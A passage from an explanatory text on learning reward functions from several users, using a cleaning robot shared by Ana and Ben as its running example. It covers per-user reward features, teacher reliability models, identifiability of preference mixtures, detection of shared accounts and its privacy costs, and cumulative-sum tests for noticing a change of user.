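The number of features controls how much the users share. Barreto and colleagues point out that with too many features, the model may effectively become a separate reward model for each person. With a single feature, two people can differ only in the size and sign of one number.

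Barreto and colleagues learn the features from data, so nobody has to write them by hand. They replace the last layer of a language model with one output per feature and train it on comparisons labelled with the rater's identity. Training fits the features and all the raters' weights together. For a new user, the features stay fixed and only that user's weights need fitting. This is ordinary logistic regression, so the fitting can't get stuck in a false optimum. The raters never have to explain their preferences. Barreto and colleagues mention two other groups that proposed the same architecture at about the same time, one of which also worked out how to choose the most useful questions for a new user.

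### More raters or more answers

A developer who wants features that suit strangers has to decide how to collect the data. Barreto and colleagues proved a bound that helps with this. Suppose m raters give n answers each. Take any fixed model, and compare its average error on those answers with its average error over the whole population, including people who were never asked. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the two is at most

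$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

The errors are on a scale from 0 to 1. V_within is how much the error varies from answer to answer for one person, and V_between is how much the average error varies from person to person. Only V_within is divided by n, so asking the same people more questions does not reduce the contribution of V_between.

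The table shows what this means with some invented variances, 0.04 within people and 0.01 between them, and δ = 0.05.

| Raters | Answers from each | Largest likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.27 |
| 10 | unlimited | 0.27 |

The first three rows all use 1,000 answers. For a fixed total, the bound is always lowest when every answer comes from a newly sampled person. (For a model trained on the same data, there is a similar bound with an extra term that grows slowly with the range of models considered.)

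Collecting only one answer from each rater would defeat the purpose of labeling answers by rater. No two answers would be known to come from the same person, so a developer couldn't tell from the data whether people's tastes differ consistently. The bound applies to the feature model only if each person also gives the few extra answers needed to fit their weights. A developer would therefore want many raters, with perhaps a dozen or more answers from each.

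The bound also concerns how well a robot serves new users, which doesn't matter for one that will only ever work for Ana and Ben. It makes sense for the manufacturer to learn the features from thousands of households and for the robot to learn Ana's and Ben's weights at home.

### Adapting to a new user from ten answers

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on about 60,000 pairs of chatbot responses, judged by simulated people. Each simulated person liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length or the number of adverbs, which gives 8,192 possible combinations of preferences. The model didn't see the 13 properties and had to learn its own features. The researchers then measured how well it predicted the choices of 500 simulated people who weren't in the training data.

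With 10 answers from each new person, a model with 32 features predicted that person's other choices correctly about 70% of the time. It clearly beat an ordinary reward model that ignores who is answering, and its advantage grew as the simulated people became more varied. With 30 answers, it could also pick responses that the new person liked better than the ordinary model's picks, and it did so more often as the number of candidate responses to the same prompt increased, up to 40.

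The most informative comparison was with a model that had personal weights but had learned its features without user labels. It did no better than the ordinary reward model. This suggests that user labels are needed from the start of training, because features learned from pooled answers leave out what people disagree about, and adding labels later doesn't restore it.

The researchers also gave 10 of a person's answers to the large chat models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o and asked them to predict the next one. Neither did better than chance. These models are from 2024 and the simulated tastes were odd, so I doubt we can infer much from this about how well current models would predict an ordinary person's answers.

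There are also reasons to be cautious about the 70%. The simulated people never made mistakes, whereas Ana and Ben each give the wrong answer 12% of the time. The simulated preferences also had exactly the form that the model assumes, a weighted sum of features. In a more realistic test, existing reward models served as the users, eight for one dataset and ten for another. The feature model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, this time with 50 answers from each new user. But the researchers had first removed the examples on which two or fewer of these users disagreed with the majority, which left the cases where personal weights are most useful.

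### When people differ only in reliability

Other methods keep a separate estimate of each known user's reliability rather than of each user's reward function. They assume that everyone has the same reward function and that some people report it more accurately than others.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) presents a model called the Hidden Utility Bandit. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, whose payoffs are unknown. In this model, each arm produces an item at random, and the agent sees the item but not how much it is worth. To find out, the agent can use a turn to ask a teacher which of two items is better. Each teacher has a rationality parameter β and a price, but all teachers share one utility function.

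One example is a system that recommends conferences to a student. The items are types of paper, the arms are conferences that publish different mixtures of them, and the teachers are three professors. One professor answers at random (β = 0), one is barely better than random (β = 0.01) and one is almost always right (β = 50). Each day, the system either recommends a conference or asks a professor to compare two types of paper.

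*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a system can often learn more by asking a less reliable teacher than by asking the most reliable one. A perfectly reliable teacher always picks the better item, whether it is slightly better or much better. A less reliable teacher makes more mistakes when the items are close in value, so the system can estimate the gap from how often the teacher is wrong. For example, a teacher with reliability β = 1 picks the better item 62% of the time if it is better by 0.5, and 88% of the time if it is better by 2. In simulations with 21 teachers, the best strategy was to begin with reliable teachers to learn which items were better, then move to less reliable ones to learn by how much.

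Barnett and colleagues' algorithm looks only one question ahead, while active teacher selection, which Freedman and colleagues propose for the Hidden Utility Bandit, plans further. It keeps a belief about the utilities and about what each arm produces. Before every turn, it simulates many futures from that belief, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, either pulling an arm or asking a particular teacher. It therefore asks only when the answer is likely to be worth the lost turn and the fee.

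The experiments covered 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each. The comparison methods explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then committed to the conference that looked best. Active teacher selection earned more discounted reward than any of them and estimated the utilities more accurately. The choice of teacher was crucial. When the algorithm could decide when to ask but got a random professor each time, it typically failed to find the best conference.

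In a second simulation, the "teachers" were symptom surveys, antigen tests and PCR tests in a COVID-19 vaccine trial, with costs and accuracies based on real data. The algorithm found the best vaccine while running few expensive tests. The assumption of a shared reward function is exactly right here, because all three tests measure whether a person is infected.

Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, short for multi-trainer interactive reinforcement learning, deal with several trainers who judge the same action. Each trainer says whether the action was the best one available, and the system combines the verdicts into one reward. To do so, it keeps a trust score for each trainer. If s is the evidence that a trainer has been right so far, and f the evidence that they have been wrong, the score is

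$$\text{trust} = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

Each trainer's trust score starts at one half. While the scores are still uncertain, the system relies mostly on a vote weighted by trust. Later it relies more on Bayes' rule, using each trainer's trust score as the probability that their verdict is correct.

Nobody tells the system which verdicts were correct, so it uses its own combined verdict as a substitute. It counts agreement with that verdict in a trainer's favour and disagreement against them, giving both more weight when the combined verdict was more confident. The system also stores past verdicts and asks again about those in which its confidence has fallen.

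In a test with 50 simulated trainers and 1,000 yes-or-no questions, Guo and colleagues found that this combination was more accurate than simple voting, weighted voting or Bayes' rule alone in almost all conditions. The main exception was when all trainers were equally reliable and often wrong. In a small navigation task with five trainers who were right 70% of the time on average, the agent came about 90% of the way to the best solution, compared with about 70% for an agent with one trainer. Asking again only about doubtful verdicts took roughly a tenth as much feedback as asking after every action.

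### Ben as an unreliable Ana

These methods work well when there is a correct answer that people know with varying accuracy. If the robot applies them to Ana and Ben, it treats Ben's own preferences as inaccurate reports of Ana's.

Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate β from answers to a single question. If P is the share of answers in which a person picks the worse option, then ln(1/P − 1) is that person's β, up to a shared scale. Suppose the robot has concluded that quiet cleaning is better than quick cleaning. Ana picks quick 12% of the time, so her β is about 2. Ben picks it 88% of the time, so his is about −2. But the Hidden Utility Bandit doesn't allow a negative β, and the closest permitted value is 0, which describes someone who answers at random. Such a person's answers are useless, so the robot would stop asking Ben questions and keep cleaning quietly, even though it knows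 who he is.

Allowing β to be negative, as *Finding the Signal in the Spam* does, makes things worse. With β = −1 for Ben, the robot treats each "quick" answer as evidence that he wants the quiet mode, so the odds in favour of quiet go up by a factor of 7.4 each time he says "quick".

The answers also don't show that Ana is the reliable one. If she and Ben have given the same number of answers, "quiet is better and Ben answers at random" and "quick is better and Ana answers at random" fit equally well. If Ana has given more, the first explanation usually fits better because it treats fewer answers as random, so the robot ends up judging reliability by who has answered most.

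With three or more people, the trust scores have the same effect, but the majority determines who loses trust. Suppose Cara moves in and also likes the quiet mode. After a quiet clean, Ana and Cara approve and Ben doesn't. All three start with a trust of 0.5, so the combined verdict is approval, and Ben's trust falls to 0.43 while the others' rises to 0.57. He now has less influence on the next verdict, which will probably go against him as well. Guo and colleagues assume that more than half of the trainers are better than chance, which is reasonable for doctors judging a treatment, but for a matter of taste it makes the majority right by definition.

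Freedman and colleagues explicitly leave differences in values outside the scope of their work. Barnett and colleagues leave teachers with different reward functions, such as people with different tastes in restaurants, to future research. Using these methods is risky when users don't share a reward function.

A robot that knows who is answering can check by also asking about the vase in the hall. Suppose Ana and Ben both value an intact vase at 6 units.

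| What the robot assumes about Ben | Chance he says "quick" | Chance he says "avoid the vase" |
|---|---|---|
| He shares Ana's reward and answers at random (β = 0) | 50% | 50% |
| He shares Ana's reward and answers backwards (β = −1) | 88% | 0.2% |
| He has his own weights | 88% | 99.8% |

Only the last row matches what Ben actually does, and a few answers to each question would be enough to show it.

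The same check works with many features. The reliability model is the special case in which each person's weight vector is a shared vector multiplied by that person's β. Suppose the robot fits separate weights for Ana and Ben. If the two vectors point in different directions, Ana and Ben want different things. If the vectors differ only in length, they want the same things but differ in how strongly they feel or how carefully they answer.

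Separate weights therefore cover both kinds of difference if there are enough answers to fit them. However, the weights can't be used to distinguish a strong preference from careful answering. This isn't a problem while the robot serves one person at a time, because the length of Ben's vector doesn't affect which mode he likes best, but it becomes one when the robot has to weigh his preferences against Ana's.

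## What unlabelled feedback can reveal about who gave it

Suppose that each answer about cleaning modes is equally likely to come from Ana or Ben, and that no answer carries a name. Half of the answers will be "quiet", because 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.5. One person who doesn't care about the mode would also answer "quiet" half the time. Any particular sequence of answers is equally probable in both cases (1 in 1,024 for a sequence of ten), so no analysis can distinguish the divided household from the indifferent person, however many answers it receives.

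Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this for any set of options on which half of the users have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half. If one half prefers the first option by d, the share of answers in its favour is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(d)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-d)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

because σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d). The strength of the preferences cancels out, so a household split by 20 units produces the same data as one split by 0.2.

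A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Ana's and Ben's preferences aren't identifiable here, but this is an unusually bad case because the order of the answers is random and the robot only asks about the one thing on which their preferences are exactly opposite.

Even with better data, the robot can't learn the users' names from unlabelled answers. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) therefore defines identifiability for several users "up to label switching". The robot might learn that one user prefers quiet and the other prefers speed, but not that the user who prefers quiet is Ana.

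### What the order of the answers adds

People in a real session don't swap places at random before every answer. Suppose the user changes with probability 0.05 between one answer and the next, so that each person gives 20 answers in a row on average. Score each "quiet" as +1 and each "quick" as −1. Ana's answers then average 0.76 and Ben's average −0.76. Two consecutive answers come from the same person 95% of the time, and their product then averages 0.76², or 0.58. The other 5% of the time it averages −0.58. Overall, the average product is

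$$0.95 \times 0.58 - 0.05 \times 0.58 = 0.52$$

This is also the correlation between consecutive answers, since the scores have mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation is 0 for the indifferent person.

A correlation of 0.52 means that 76% of consecutive answers match, compared with 50% for the indifferent person. In a session of 30 answers, about 22 of the 29 consecutive pairs would match in Ana and Ben's household. The indifferent person would produce at least 22 matches in only about one session in 250.

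Matches alone aren't evidence of two users, though. If Ana gave all thirty answers, 79% of consecutive answers would match. A fairly even tally combined with many matches is the sign of two users, but it can only appear if there was a handover. With a 5% chance of a handover between consecutive answers, 23% of thirty-answer sessions have none.

With enough data, the robot can also work out how often the users change and how strongly they feel. The correlation between answers two places apart is 0.47, which is 0.9 times the correlation between neighbours. That factor equals 1 − 2 × 0.05, which gives the chance of a change. Dividing 0.52 by 0.9 gives 0.58, whose square root is 0.76, the average score of a person who prefers quiet by 2. (This shortcut assumes two users with equal and opposite preferences, and equally likely handovers in each direction.)

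Habit could also produce the correlation. An indifferent person who repeats their last answer 76% of the time has the same correlation of 0.52 between consecutive answers. But between answers two places apart, that person's correlation drops to 0.27, while the household's is still 0.47. Telling a habitual person from a household takes a longer session, and doing so soon enough to help Ben is a separate problem.

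### Questions that expose a split

If the order of the answers is missing or random, the robot can still learn something from other questions. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer, by 2 units, that the robot cleans the kitchen before the hall. Between them, they answer "quiet" 50% of the time and "kitchen first" 88% of the time. One person who doesn't care about the mode but wants the kitchen cleaned first would give the same percentages.

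Now the robot offers a choice between cleaning quietly, starting with the hall, and cleaning quickly, starting with the kitchen. Ana values both options equally and picks the quiet one half the time. Ben prefers the quick one by 4 and picks the quiet one 2% of the time. Together they pick the quiet option 26% of the time, whereas the single person would pick it 12% of the time.

A mixture model can account for the 26%. In such a model, each piece of feedback comes from one of several reward functions, and the share from each is unknown. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model can't in general reproduce a mixture of Bradley–Terry models.

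Showing that there is more than one user is easier than finding out what each of them wants. With n options, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to ask about, and each pair gives one percentage, the share of answers that prefer one option to the other. With two users, the unknowns are the n − 1 differences in reward between options for each user and the share of answers that came from the first user, which makes 2n − 1 in total. Four options give 6 percentages for 7 unknowns, and five options give 10 percentages for 9.

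Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that five options are enough in almost all cases. This result, called generic identifiability, means that rewards drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being an exception. Exactly opposite rewards with equal shares are one exception, and I expect trouble close to this case too.

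If Ana gives 51% of the answers instead of 50%, every percentage is still close to one half, and the robot would need an enormous number of answers to use the differences. The proof assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't give that number.

The result also depends on the Bradley–Terry model's logistic formula. The 26% points to two users only because that formula predicts 12% for one. A single person who finds trade-offs confusing might give the same answers.

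Offering three options at once also helps. Suppose the robot has a halfway mode worth 1 unit to each of them.

| Choice | Ana | Ben | Half each | One indifferent person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, when offered quiet or quick | 88% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| Quiet, when offered quiet or halfway | 73% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Quiet, when offered all three | 67% | 9% | 38% | 33% |
| Halfway, when offered all three | 24% | 24% | 24% | 33% |
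| Quick, when offered all three | 9% | 67% | 38% | 33% |

The household still splits evenly on every choice between two modes, but when offered all three, it picks the halfway mode less often than an indifferent person would. Chidambaram and colleagues show that one choice among three options from each user is enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. This requires unlimited users, rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and enough variety in the options.

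The variety matters because one person who values the halfway mode 0.43 less than the other two modes would also choose the three modes 38%, 24% and 38% of the time. In a two-way choice, that person would pick quiet over halfway 61% of the time, compared with 50% for the household. Even then, the robot needs more than a hundred three-way answers to distinguish 24% from 33% with reasonable confidence. When handovers are rare, it needs far fewer answers if it uses their order as evidence.

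### Rankings and the number of users

A ranking contains several choices that all come from one person. The usual model for it is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. The person picks a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, and so on, with each option's chance proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \succ \dots \succ a_m)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{e^{r(a_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{m} e^{r(a_j)}}$$

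For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. In a mixture, the entire ranking comes from the reward function of one randomly selected user.

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why the length of a ranking matters. In one population, half the people rank four responses A, B, C, D, and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. In a second population, half rank them A, B, D, C, and the other half rank them B, A, C, D. If each person ranks only three of the responses, the two populations produce identical data. Only a ranking of all four shows whether the people who put A before B also put C before D.

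Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, worked out how many options are needed for k users who rank m options. If m is at most 2k − 1, some mixtures have a twin, meaning a different mixture that produces exactly the same rankings. For two users, four options are enough to rule out twins completely. With six or more options, generic identifiability holds if

$$k \le \left\lfloor \frac{m-2}{2} \right\rfloor !$$

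where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial.

| Options ranked | Some mixtures have twins with | Almost no mixtures have twins with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 or more users | 2 users (none at all do) |
| 6 | 4 or more users | up to 2 users |
| 8 | 5 or more users | up to 6 users |
| 10 | 6 or more users | up to 24 users |

The two conditions can overlap. With eight options and five users, twins exist, but a randomly chosen mixture has zero probability of having one.

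These limits matter for anyone who interprets the groups that a mixture model finds. Zhao and colleagues point to an earlier analysis of an Irish election, which fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates. Four blocs would need at least eight candidates to avoid the proven failure, and the generic guarantee starts at six, so a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well.

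Li and colleagues trained a small language model on synthetic rankings to test whether it could tell which group each ranking came from. With pairwise comparisons, it did no better than chance at sorting rankings among three or four groups, but with longer rankings it could recover the groups. Since long rankings are expensive to collect, their method adds computer-generated responses to each list and assumes that people would rank them last. This improved grouping accuracy by 43.7% on average over simpler models, though the added responses reflect an assumption about people's preferences rather than new feedback from them.

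### Learning two reward functions from a robot's users

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) used a Plackett–Luce mixture to learn from people whose identity the robot didn't know. For each question, one person ranked six recorded movements. The researchers chose six partly because of Zhao and colleagues' guarantee for two reward functions.

The robot keeps a probability distribution over the weights of both users' reward functions and the share of answers that comes from each user. It represents this distribution with a set of samples, each a complete guess about both users. To choose a question, it looks for six movements whose ranking is hard to predict from all the guesses together but easy to predict from any one of them. The answer to such a question rules out many guesses. Finding the best series of questions is computationally intractable,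 so the method picks one question at a time.

In simulations with 100 pairs of users, a model with one reward function did not improve over 15 questions, while the error of a model with two fell steadily. Further simulations tested a method of choosing questions. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, it needed about 35% less data than random questions and about 60% less than an older method to predict rankings equally well. With a Fetch robot, which has a single arm, it needed about 25% less than either.

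Myers and colleagues then ran two user studies. In the first, 24 people ranked LunarLander flights. Each question came with one of two instructions, either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. The robot's model received the rankings but not the instructions. With the chosen questions, the model was as accurate after 9 or 10 rankings as it was after 15 with random questions.

The second study is closer to Ana and Ben's situation. Thirteen pairs of people watched videos of the Fetch robot putting a banana on a shelf. The top shelf was normally for cooked meals, the middle one was for fruit but was full, and the bottom one held toys. Each question went to one member of the pair at random, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The chosen questions sped up learning early on, but both methods reached similar accuracy by the end, with a saving of about 10%.

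Because the order was random, the method couldn't use the evidence that long turns would provide. The studies measured how well the model predicted ten further rankings, so they don't show how often it attributed a ranking to the right person. The method also requires the number of reward functions to be set in advance. Myers and colleagues suggest fitting the model with several numbers and comparing the results.

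### Noise, lasting disagreement and missing answers

Rankings take effort, and a robot may only be able to ask simple questions. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what such questions can reveal without assuming the Bradley–Terry model or any other formula for how rewards produce answers. For each question, they define three quantities:

- μ is the average answer, with the two options scored +1 and −1.
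- τ is the lasting disagreement, defined as the variance between people's own average answers.
- α is the share of responses that are really neither option, such as a tie or a refusal, which a forced choice hides.

They assume that someone who has no preference but has to choose picks by a fair coin flip. Single unlabelled answers then determine μ and nothing else. The other two quantities can take any values that satisfy

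$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

If half the answers are "quiet", μ is 0. The household might contain one erratic person (τ = 0, α = 0), two people who always disagree (τ = 1, α = 0), or people who have no preference and would say so if they could (τ = 0, α = 1). Ana and Ben have τ = 0.58 and α = 0. These cases call for different responses, but no test based on single answers can distinguish any two of them with a worst-case error rate below one half.

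Asking the same person twice reveals τ, because it equals the covariance between the two answers:

$$\tau = E[Y_1 Y_2] - \mu^2$$

The robot needs to know only that both answers came from the same person, not who that person is. Ana and Ben each disagree with themselves 21% of the time, while two answers from randomly chosen members of the household disagree 50% of the time. The gap of 29 percentage points is exactly τ/2, so τ is 0.58. Consecutive answers in a session are imperfect repeats, so their correlation is 0.52, slightly below τ.

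Repeating a question doesn't reveal α, because a person who flips a coin each time looks the same as an erratic one. Adding a "no preference" button reveals α but leaves τ unknown. With both repeated questions and the button, the robot can determine all three quantities. Saravanan and colleagues tested this in simulations with 512 single answers and up to 64 of each of the two richer kinds of feedback. They found that the robot reliably chose the right response (averaging away noise, personalising or asking for more information) only when it had both richer kinds.

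The formal guarantee requires much more data. For a single question with τ and α at least 0.15 away from the thresholds for action, reaching 95% confidence takes about 6,800 repeated pairs. A household will never provide that many, although the simulations suggest that far fewer would usually be enough. The proof's assumption that a person's two answers are independent is a more practical concern. Someone asked the same question twice in a minute may repeat their first answer just to be consistent, which would look like lasting disagreement.

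Knowing that two answers came from the same user also helps when one policy has to serve everyone. Unlabelled comparisons aren't enough to recover the average of people's rewards, but Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each answer with another from the same user allows an approximate correction. The correction works because paired answers contain information about how much people differ.

### Finding the people behind a shared film account

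In *Guess Who Rated This Movie*, Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2012) tried to work out from real households' film ratings alone whether several people shared an account, and who had given each rating.

Like Barreto and colleagues' model, theirs combines shared features with personal weights. Person i's rating of film j is

$$r_j = u_i \cdot v_j + z_i + \text{noise}$$

where v_j holds the film's features, learned from everyone's ratings, u_i holds the person's weights, and z_i is how generously they rate in general. If films had only one feature, such as the amount of action, a graph of one person's ratings against it would lie close to a straight line. A shared account would produce two lines. With more features, each line becomes a flat surface in a higher-dimensional space, called a subspace, and sorting the ratings means finding which surface each one is closest to.

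The most useful algorithm first assigns the films to two people at random. It then fits a surface to each person's films, reassigns every film to the surface that better predicts its rating, and repeats. The researchers tested whether an account was shared by checking if two surfaces fitted much better than one, with a penalty for the extra complexity.

The first dataset, from a 2011 competition, included 272 two-person households whose members had rated films separately. The researchers merged each household's ratings but kept a record of who gave each one so they could check the results. For the second dataset, they made 300 artificial households by pairing Netflix users at random. When comparing a shared account with a single-user account, the test scored the shared one higher 77% of the time in the first dataset and 98% in the second.

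The 98% figure is probably inflated. The artificial households were pairs of strangers, whose tastes may differ more than those of people who live together. The researchers also picked the Netflix users from accounts that their method had already classified as belonging to one person, which made the single-user accounts easier to recognise.

At one setting, the test flagged about 70% of the shared accounts, and 40% of the accounts it flagged had only one user. A third of the accounts in both datasets were shared, so the test wrongly flagged about 23% of the single-user accounts. If only a tenth of accounts were shared, three-quarters of the flagged accounts would be false alarms at the same error rates.

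Within the flagged accounts, the algorithm assigned more than 60% of films to the right person. The lowest possible score is 50%, because the two labels are interchangeable. In the real households, the result was clearly better than chance for 41% of accounts. The algorithm worked well when the two people had different tastes and poorly when their tastes were similar, though a single profile does less harm in that case. Even in households where most films were hard to assign, it could assign a few with high confidence.

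The researchers also applied the test to 54,390 Netflix accounts with more than 500 ratings each. They classified 17,558 as shared using a standard statistical criterion, and 4,072 using a more cautious method. Nobody knows how many were actually shared. One account split into science fiction and romance. Another split into children's films and dramas, which suggests that a child and an adult shared it.

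Splitting the accounts gave mixed results for recommendations. When the system recommended three films for each inferred person, the list contained 14% more of the two users' favourites than a list from a single profile, but its predictions of individual ratings were about 14% worse. The researchers attribute this to the fact that the two people rate most films similarly, and those films dominate the average error, while the lists of favourites depend more on the few films they rate differently. Blending the joint profile with the separate ones improved both the lists and the rating predictions. A cleaning robot has to pick one mode, whereas a film service can show choices for both people on one screen without knowing who is watching.

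### Two people or one person with two moods

The account that split into science fiction and romance might belong to a couple, or to one person who watches science fiction alone and romances with friends. Myers and colleagues mention a driver who is usually timid but drives more aggressively when in a hurry. Sorting that driver's feedback by reward function would make it look as if it came from two drivers, but sorting it by person would merge two different reward functions.

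The same thing could happen with the cleaning robot. Suppose Ana lives alone and prefers quiet by 2 when she is working but quick by 2 when she is expecting visitors. Her answers could look exactly like those of Ana and Ben taking turns, as they could if she had changed her mind. The robot then couldn't tell whether one person or two had given them, even if it correctly marked every point where the preference changed.

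This affects what the robot can assume about other questions, though not which mode it should use right now. If Ana told it about the vase while she was working, she probably feels the same way when she has visitors. If the other answers come from Ben, the robot should be less sure that he shares her view. Comparing the two groups of answers on many other questions gives a hint about whether they come from one person, since a person's other tastes may stay the same across moods. But people who live together also agree about many things, as Ana and Ben do about the vase.

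Better evidence of who gave an answer has to come from something other than the answers, such as the user's voice. If the robot recognises voices correctly 95% of the time, a match to Ana's voice multiplies the odds in favour of Ana over Ben by 19. That is only about as much evidence as one and a half answers about the cleaning mode, each of which multiplies the odds by 7.4. But voice recognition can distinguish Ben from Ana when she is in a hurry, which the answers can't do.

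A login is more reliable if people use it, but Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues note that viewers find login screens a nuisance, especially on devices without a keyboard, and keep sharing accounts even when a service offers separate ones. The robot could also ask whether someone new is in charge. Asking is an interruption, but a follow-up question can also reveal a change of mood, which a voice match or a login can't.

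All of these methods collect information that the household may not want to give. Voice recognition requires a stored voice profile for each resident, and perhaps for guests who never agreed to one. Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues point out that sharing an account can give people some privacy because it hides who lives in the home. Their method weakens that protection using only ratings, and a company could sell what it learns about a household to advertisers. They suggest that people might alter their ratings to make an account look shared, for example to hide their gender.

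A robot could keep Ana's and Ben's preferences apart without knowing their names if each of them pressed their own unnamed button when they took over. But a record of the presses would still show how many people use the robot and when each of them is at home.

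## Detecting a change of user and discounting older feedback

If Ben takes over from Ana without saying so, the cleaning robot's main clue is that the answers stop matching what it has learned. If people never made mistakes when answering, one surprising answer would be enough to detect the switch. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, with such error-free feedback, a learner's mistakes are proportional to the number of changes if it corrects itself after the first error following each change, but proportional to the length of the session if it ignores feedback on its own actions.

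Ana says "quick" by mistake in about one of every eight answers. If the robot reacted to every unexpected answer, it would keep discarding what it knows about her, but waiting for overwhelming evidence of a new user would leave Ben with the wrong mode.

### The cumulative-sum test

The standard way to handle this trade-off is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, set it out step by step. The test scores each answer by how much more probable it is after the change than before it, adds the score to a running sum W, and resets the sum to zero whenever it would go negative:

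$$W_t=\max\left(0,\; W_{t-1}+\ln\frac{P(\text{answer}_t\mid\text{after})}{P(\text{answer}_t\mid\text{before})}\right)$$

When W reaches a threshold h, the test raises an alarm.

To detect a change from Ana to Ben, each "quick" adds 2 to a running sum and each "quiet" subtracts 2. While Ana is answering, the sum stays mostly at zero, with an occasional jump to 2 when she says "quick" by mistake. If Ben then answers "quick, quick, quiet, quick, quick, quick", the sum goes 2, 4, 2, 4, 6, 8.

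Because the sum can't fall below zero, a hundred answers from Ana leave it at or near zero, and the time the robot takes to detect the change to Ben doesn't depend on how long she was there. With the single-user tally, Ben needed about a hundred answers to offset hers. The last moment the sum was zero is also the best estimate of when Ben took over, so the robot can attribute the answers since then to him.

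Flynn and Yoo prove that the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h answers. A threshold of ln 1000, or 6.9, therefore gives about one false alarm per thousand answers at most. After the change, the sum rises on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which measures how much evidence for the change each answer supplies. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. For Ben,

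$$D = 0.88\times 2-0.12\times 2=1.52, \qquad \text{delay}\approx\frac{h}{D}=\frac{6.9}{1.52}=4.5$$

so the robot should notice him in about five answers. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, report that no test with equally rare false alarms can do appreciably better, once the permitted rate is low enough. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to the words a language model produces, gives the intuition: to keep false alarms down to one in a thousand, a test has to collect ln 1000 nats before it stops, and each answer brings only D of them.

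Because the sum moves in steps of 2 here, we can calculate the trade-off exactly. A threshold of 6.9 means waiting until the sum reaches 8.

| The sum must reach | Average answers to a false alarm | Average answers before the robot notices Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 607 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 4,520 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 33,440 | 6.4 |

Each extra step makes false alarms about seven times rarer and costs Ben only 1.3 answers. (The delays assume that the sum is at zero when he arrives, which is the worst case for him. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no test has the shortest delay for every possible moment of change, so Lorden proposed in 1971 to judge tests by their worst case.)

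An older method, the Shewhart chart, tests each answer on its own, so in this household it would either raise an alarm at every "quick", including Ana's slips, or never raise one.

The false-alarm rate here is per answer. With 30 answers per session, one false alarm per thousand answers means about one every 33 sessions, which a household might well tolerate.

### Small changes and unfamiliar users

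Suppose the newcomer also prefers quiet, but by 1 instead of 2, and so says "quiet" 73% of the time, compared with Ana's 88%. Each answer now provides only 0.083 nats, so the delay is 6.9/0.083, or about 83 answers.

Often this doesn't matter, because quiet is still the right mode. But suppose quiet cleaning uses extra electricity worth 1.5 units. Then Ana is 0.5 units better off with quiet cleaning, and the newcomer is 0.5 units better off with quick cleaning. If the robot cleans once per answer, the newcomer loses about 42 units before the robot detects the change. Ben would lose 3.5 units per clean, but for only five cleans, a total of about 18. So a small change can cause a larger total loss than a large one.

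The calculation also assumes that the newcomer's preferences are known in advance. A test built to detect Ben, with its steps of 2, would take about 175 answers on average to react to the person who prefers quiet by 1. Flynn and Yoo's own method doesn't require specifying the newcomer's preferences. It compares incoming data with stored samples from before the change, and its sum rises if the two differ enough. In their illustration, the data changed at step 200. The ordinary test, which was given the exact change to look for, raised its alarm at step 212, and the new method raised its alarm at step 225. Not knowing the change in advance clearly delays detection, but one run with hand-picked thresholds doesn't measure the delay very well.

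Missed handovers make later ones harder to detect. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) notes that a missed change turns the "before" side of the comparison into a mixture. If half of the robot's record of past answers is Ana's and half is Ben's, the robot expects "quiet" 50% of the time. On Ben's next turn, each answer then provides 0.33 nats of evidence of a change instead of 1.52, so the robot needs about 21 answers to detect the handover.

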